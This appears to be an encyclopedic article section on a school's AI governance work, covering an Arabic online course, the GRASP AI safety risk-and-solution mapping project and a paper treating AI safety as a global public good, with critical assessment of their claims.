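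In November the school also opened registration for its Arabic-language online course with UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School, which it had announced at that year's World Government Summit. UNESCO pays for the course, so accepted participants take it free. The course covers subjects such as data governance, cybersecurity, law and ethics, and those who finish receive a certificate from the business school. Separate courses with the IEEE will train certified assessors of AI ethics.

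Salem said that the partnership with Oxford and UNESCO aims to reach 25 million Arab public employees, as quoted in Al Bayan's *إدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتحول الرقمي باللغة العربية* (2026). The target covers 22 countries and is more than 800 times the number of people who completed the school's own programmes in its first twenty years. The announcement gave no enrolment figures and no date for reaching the target. An online course can grow far faster than classroom teaching, but students still need time to take it. AI for Good, a UN platform, lists the original English and Spanish version as 12 hours long. At that length, 25 million people would need 300 million hours, and governments would have to release many employees from work to take the course.

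## Work on AI safety: the GRASP project and the global public good paper

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Salem's survey of AI companies touched on it only through questions about risk assessments and outside audits. By early 2025 the school was working on it directly through its GRASP mapping project. In March 2025 Salem co-wrote a paper with 15 others on AI safety as a global public good, meaning a good whose benefits cross borders, that people can't easily be excluded from, and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

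### From Project SAFE to GRASP

GRASP grew out of Project SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI) at the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that brings governments and experts together. The G7 governments had asked the partnership for practical projects on generative AI. One part of SAFE dealt with testing AI models and governing their data. The other part, which became GRASP, was a map of safety measures for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

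*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), by Cyrus Hodes and Vincent Corruble, is the fullest account of the work. To explain why the map matters, they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Until then, Salem had studied very different subjects, namely public services and small companies. The partnership joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in mid-2024. Hodes and Corruble had planned their report before that, so it did not go to the member governments for approval and does not represent their positions.

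The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded the project together with the partnership's support centre in Tokyo and the school itself. The school led the project's execution, and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, was the lead research agency. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, CeSIA supervised the technical work, devised the classification of risks and solutions, and automated tools for reviewing the literature. Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance helped with the literature review.

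The school launched GRASP in Paris on 9 February 2025 at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the AI Action Summit, ITEdgeNews reported. The OECD article presents the move to Dubai as a way to bring in more organisations from outside the West. Salem had made a similar demand two months earlier, when he called global AI governance an elite club. But the researchers who built the map worked in London, Paris, Dubai and Beijing, so the project did little to include the poorer countries he had said were missing.

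### How the map works

Hodes and Corruble say that earlier databases mostly listed risks, whereas theirs connects each risk to ways of reducing it. The map covers eight areas:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious or criminal use
- negative externalities, such as economic and environmental harm
- system failures and limitations
- loss of control
- race dynamics, or the pressure on developers to build advanced AI before their rivals do

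The researchers started from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts risks into seven domains. Loss of control and race dynamics are not separate domains in the repository, but GRASP gives each its own heading, which fits its focus on advanced AI.

For example, an official considering an AI system that sorts job applications could open a risk article in the map's discrimination area. The article defines the problem, describes its main causes and points to related risks. Tags show the type of harm (such as a violation of rights), the kind of AI involved, and whether the problem arises before or after a system goes into use.

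The article then links to solutions, which for discrimination include audit frameworks and runtime monitoring. An audit before the system goes into use might reveal that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Monitoring could catch a gap that appears later, for instance when a different group of people starts applying. Each solution article describes how the method works, the available tools and the known limitations.

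Lastly, the map links risks and solutions to rules and standards, including the European Union's AI Act and guidelines from the American standards agency NIST. For this official, the relevant requirement in the Act would be that providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, check their data for bias.

The official would now know that audits exist, but not how much bias they catch. Hodes and Corruble acknowledge that the map "primarily catalogs available solutions" and advise readers to consult experts before choosing one. But in the same report they say the map will help people apply "proven safety measures", and the OECD article guarantees access to the most effective solutions. Both promises go too far, because a listing shows just that somebody has proposed or built a method. Only tests on real systems can show whether it works.

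The gaps in the map need similar care. Hodes and Corruble want governments and funders to look for risks with few or no solutions and direct money there. But an empty entry may mean either that nobody has a solution or that the researchers had not yet written about one. They describe the map as "not exhaustive", so the second explanation will often be right.

### Size and present state

At the launch, the organisers said they had analysed more than 80 types of risk and classified more than 200 solutions. A month later, Hodes and Corruble counted about 80 articles covering both risks and solutions. Both counts can be correct, because one solution article may describe several tools and narrower methods. But if all 80 risks had their own articles, none would be left for the solutions, so many of the items in the launch figures probably have no article of their own.

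The team also seems to have finished in a hurry, since the published report still has a placeholder where the map's web address should be.

According to the OECD article, the map would be updated continuously, while Hodes and Corruble said the schedule would depend on funding. In April 2026 the school's page on the project, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*, still described the map as forthcoming on the OECD site, although Hodes and Corruble had thanked the OECD team in March 2025 for building the platform that hosts it. The page listed no new totals or updates. It is evidently out of date, which suggests the project has slowed since its launch, though the researchers may have changed the map without updating the page.

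By June 2026, MIT had extended its repository to cover real AI incidents and to link laws and policies to the risks they address. This makes GRASP's links to regulation less distinctive, but GRASP's catalogue of technical methods remains the more unusual part.

In November 2026, Salem mentioned an unnamed AI safety monitoring project to Al Bayan. He probably meant GRASP, since he co-directs it, its scope is global, and he also mentioned partnerships with research centres linked to the OECD. But monitoring means following changes over time, which the 2025 map did not do, so he may have meant a successor.

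### Salem's part in GRASP

St Antony's College calls Salem the co-director of GRASP, but the launch announcement names Hodes as its leader and does not mention Salem. The school's profile *Cyrus Hodes* also says that Hodes leads the project. Its profile of Salem has a long list of his work that does not include GRASP.

Hodes and Corruble, who wrote the report themselves, give the most precise description. They credit Salem and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie of CeSIA with leading "project support". These accounts are consistent if Hodes ran the project and Salem organised the school's contribution of staff and money. "Co-director" is a reasonable title for that role, and Salem may have received it after the launch. But CeSIA did the classification, and there is no evidence that Salem wrote the map's entries.

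Hodes is a non-resident fellow at the school and has a commercial interest in the field as a partner in a fund that invests in responsible AI. The OECD article lists investors among the map's users and says the map can show start-ups where the market opportunities are. Nothing suggests that his interest affected which methods the researchers included.

### The idea of AI safety as a public good

Salem co-wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), whose lead authors, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, work at Oxford. He is listed thirteenth. The other authors include researchers from Cambridge, Beijing and Shanghai, along with one each from CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute, two of GRASP's partners. According to a note, there are so many authors that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point", so it is unsafe to attribute any particular claim in the paper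 to Salem.

The idea of AI safety as a public good predates the 2025 paper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international research project and notes in a supporting footnote that AI safety, as a public good, may lack funding by default. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 used the term in its title. Jing Zhao and Kai Jia, who later worked on the 2025 paper, appear to be among its authors.

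The best-known use of the term came in September 2024, when AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good", in a statement that Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The scientists proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness and a duty on developers to show that their most capable systems are safe. They also wanted independent funds for safety research that would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development.

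The Venice scientists used the phrase "global public good" to call for action. In a paper published six months later, Blomquist and colleagues asked whether AI safety is a global public good and whether calling it one would help.

### Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. It is hard to keep people from catching ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for everyone else. The publisher of an academic journal can shut out people who don't pay, but one person's reading doesn't leave less for others. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can exclude others from it or use it up.

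Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a safety measure costs $3 million and would save ten countries $1 million each, or $10 million in total. No country would spend $3 million to save $1 million, and each would rather let another pay. If one country expected to save $5 million, it would pay for the measure alone, and the other nine would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety this way. They also warn that powers acting separately may drive each other into a race, which would undo some of the benefit.

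In the paper, the authors place the public goods in AI safety at three levels:

| Level | What counts as a public good | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Safe and reliable systems, and openly shared testing tools | People must build and maintain them, and some also make AI more capable |
| Knowledge | Scientific understanding of AI and its risks | A few institutions and regions hold most of the expertise |
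| Institutional | Good practice in governance and plans for responding to incidents | Countries need scarce specialists to apply them |

The authors are not sure whether knowledge and institutions are public goods in themselves or only tools for producing the real one, which is safety. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are not public goods, since a laboratory that hires a researcher takes that person from another laboratory.

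The distinction between safety and its tools is useful because a company can keep a testing method secret, but if the method stops somebody from using AI to design a dangerous virus, it protects everyone. However, this argument is much stronger for catastrophes that cross borders than for the local harms that the paper also includes in AI safety. For example, a fair recruitment system in one country mainly helps the people who apply for jobs there.

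GRASP fits the knowledge level well, because one reader's use of the map doesn't limit anyone else's. It also has the usual funding problem, because the people who benefit from updates don't pay for them.

### Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health

Blomquist and colleagues use earlier problems to show that different goods need different kinds of cooperation. Phasing out the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer required wide participation from the countries that made and used them, and common standards for assessing AI may need the same. Disease control is only as good as its weakest point, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. Similarly, every country where people develop or use AI would need basic monitoring. In other cases, one breakthrough can serve everybody. A better way to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended is an example,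 and it would justify concentrating money on a few strong research teams, provided they share the result.

The authors argue from the history of nuclear safety that rules often begin at the national level. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States, which later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. The authors conclude that national and regional AI rules could become the basis for global ones.

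This is the least convincing of the comparisons, because in all three fields governments learned from accidents that left them time to improve. The paper itself states that once developers have released an advanced AI system, it may be too late to correct mistakes. Starting with local rules is sensible for problems such as unreliable infrastructure, but a poor plan for a harm that could spread worldwide before anyone writes the second set of rules.

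The authors identify other limits to the comparison. Clean air exists naturally, whereas people have to create and maintain AI safety. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their growth, and they may see AI safety rules the same way. Climate negotiators responded with "common but differentiated responsibilities", which let duties vary between countries. Even so, critics of climate agreements argue that powerful states used the language of shared duty to spread the burden of a problem they had largely caused.

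### Objections to the public good framing

That criticism leads to the objection that the few companies and states building the most advanced AI may find it easier to avoid their duty if safety becomes everybody's. Blomquist and colleagues reply that cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers, and that the remedy should match the problem. There is no point in negotiating a treaty about something one company can fix itself. This is a good answer in principle, and the climate talks show that shared goals can coexist with unequal duties.

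The overlap between safety and capability is a more serious objection because it threatens the free sharing on which the technical and knowledge levels depend. Research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. Better methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers, for example, help people oversee it but can also help developers build more powerful systems. A government may then refuse to share safety research for fear of helping a rival, and sharing it could increase the danger.

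The authors propose separating the two kinds of work where possible. They think countries could, with little risk, share incident plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. For more sensitive research, they suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure, so that others can adopt a method without learning every technical detail.

The paper is inconsistent about which safety research can be separated from capability research. It gives interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as an example of research that may increase capability, but later lists interpretability tools among those that can be "credibly separated" from it. It also puts oversight methods in both groups. Its answer therefore works for the simpler measures but doesn't settle whether the most valuable research can be separated.

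Blomquist and colleagues end with research questions rather than policy proposals. They ask what minimum safety requirements every country should guarantee, how to pay for research that benefits everyone, and how to tell real safety improvements from "safety-washing", in which developers present more capable AI as safer AI. They also ask how far calling something a global public good has ever led countries to act together. Until that question is answered, the term is more useful for describing the problem than for solving it.

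*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies similar reasoning to what happens after prevention fails. Preparing for an AI emergency benefits many parties, but only a few bear the cost, so those few invest too little. Mengesha goes further than Blomquist and colleagues by proposing remedies adapted from fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination.

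### A safety institute for the UAE

In July 2025 the school published a policy brief, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, which argues that the UAE should set up its own AI safety institute. The school's catalogue lists no author for it. The brief appears under "Future Government and Innovation", the name of the research group that Salem leads, but that is not enough to attribute it to him.

The brief argues largely from national interest. The UAE is investing heavily in AI computing centres, and its 2025 agreements with the United States oblige it to stop advanced technology from reaching others. A safety institute would help it meet those obligations and gain influence over international standards. Blomquist and colleagues had warned that a national security approach can attract money and attention, but can also narrow the range of risks governments consider and make cooperation harder.

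Yet they also suggested that countries with advanced AI that stay out of the great powers' rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". The brief claims a similar role for the UAE, as a trusted partner of competing AI powers. The agreements with Washington make this claim harder to defend, since China may not see a country with such obligations as neutral.

### Salem's own statements

Salem has said little about AI safety under his own name. He appears to have no solo article or full talk on the subject in English or Arabic, and his remark to Al Bayan about the monitoring project was one item in a list. It is therefore unknown whether he shares the Venice scientists' fear of losing control of AI.

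Salem's clearest recorded concern, which he raised at the 2024 forum, is about who makes the decisions. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about developing countries, and that part of their paper most resembles his earlier public remarks.
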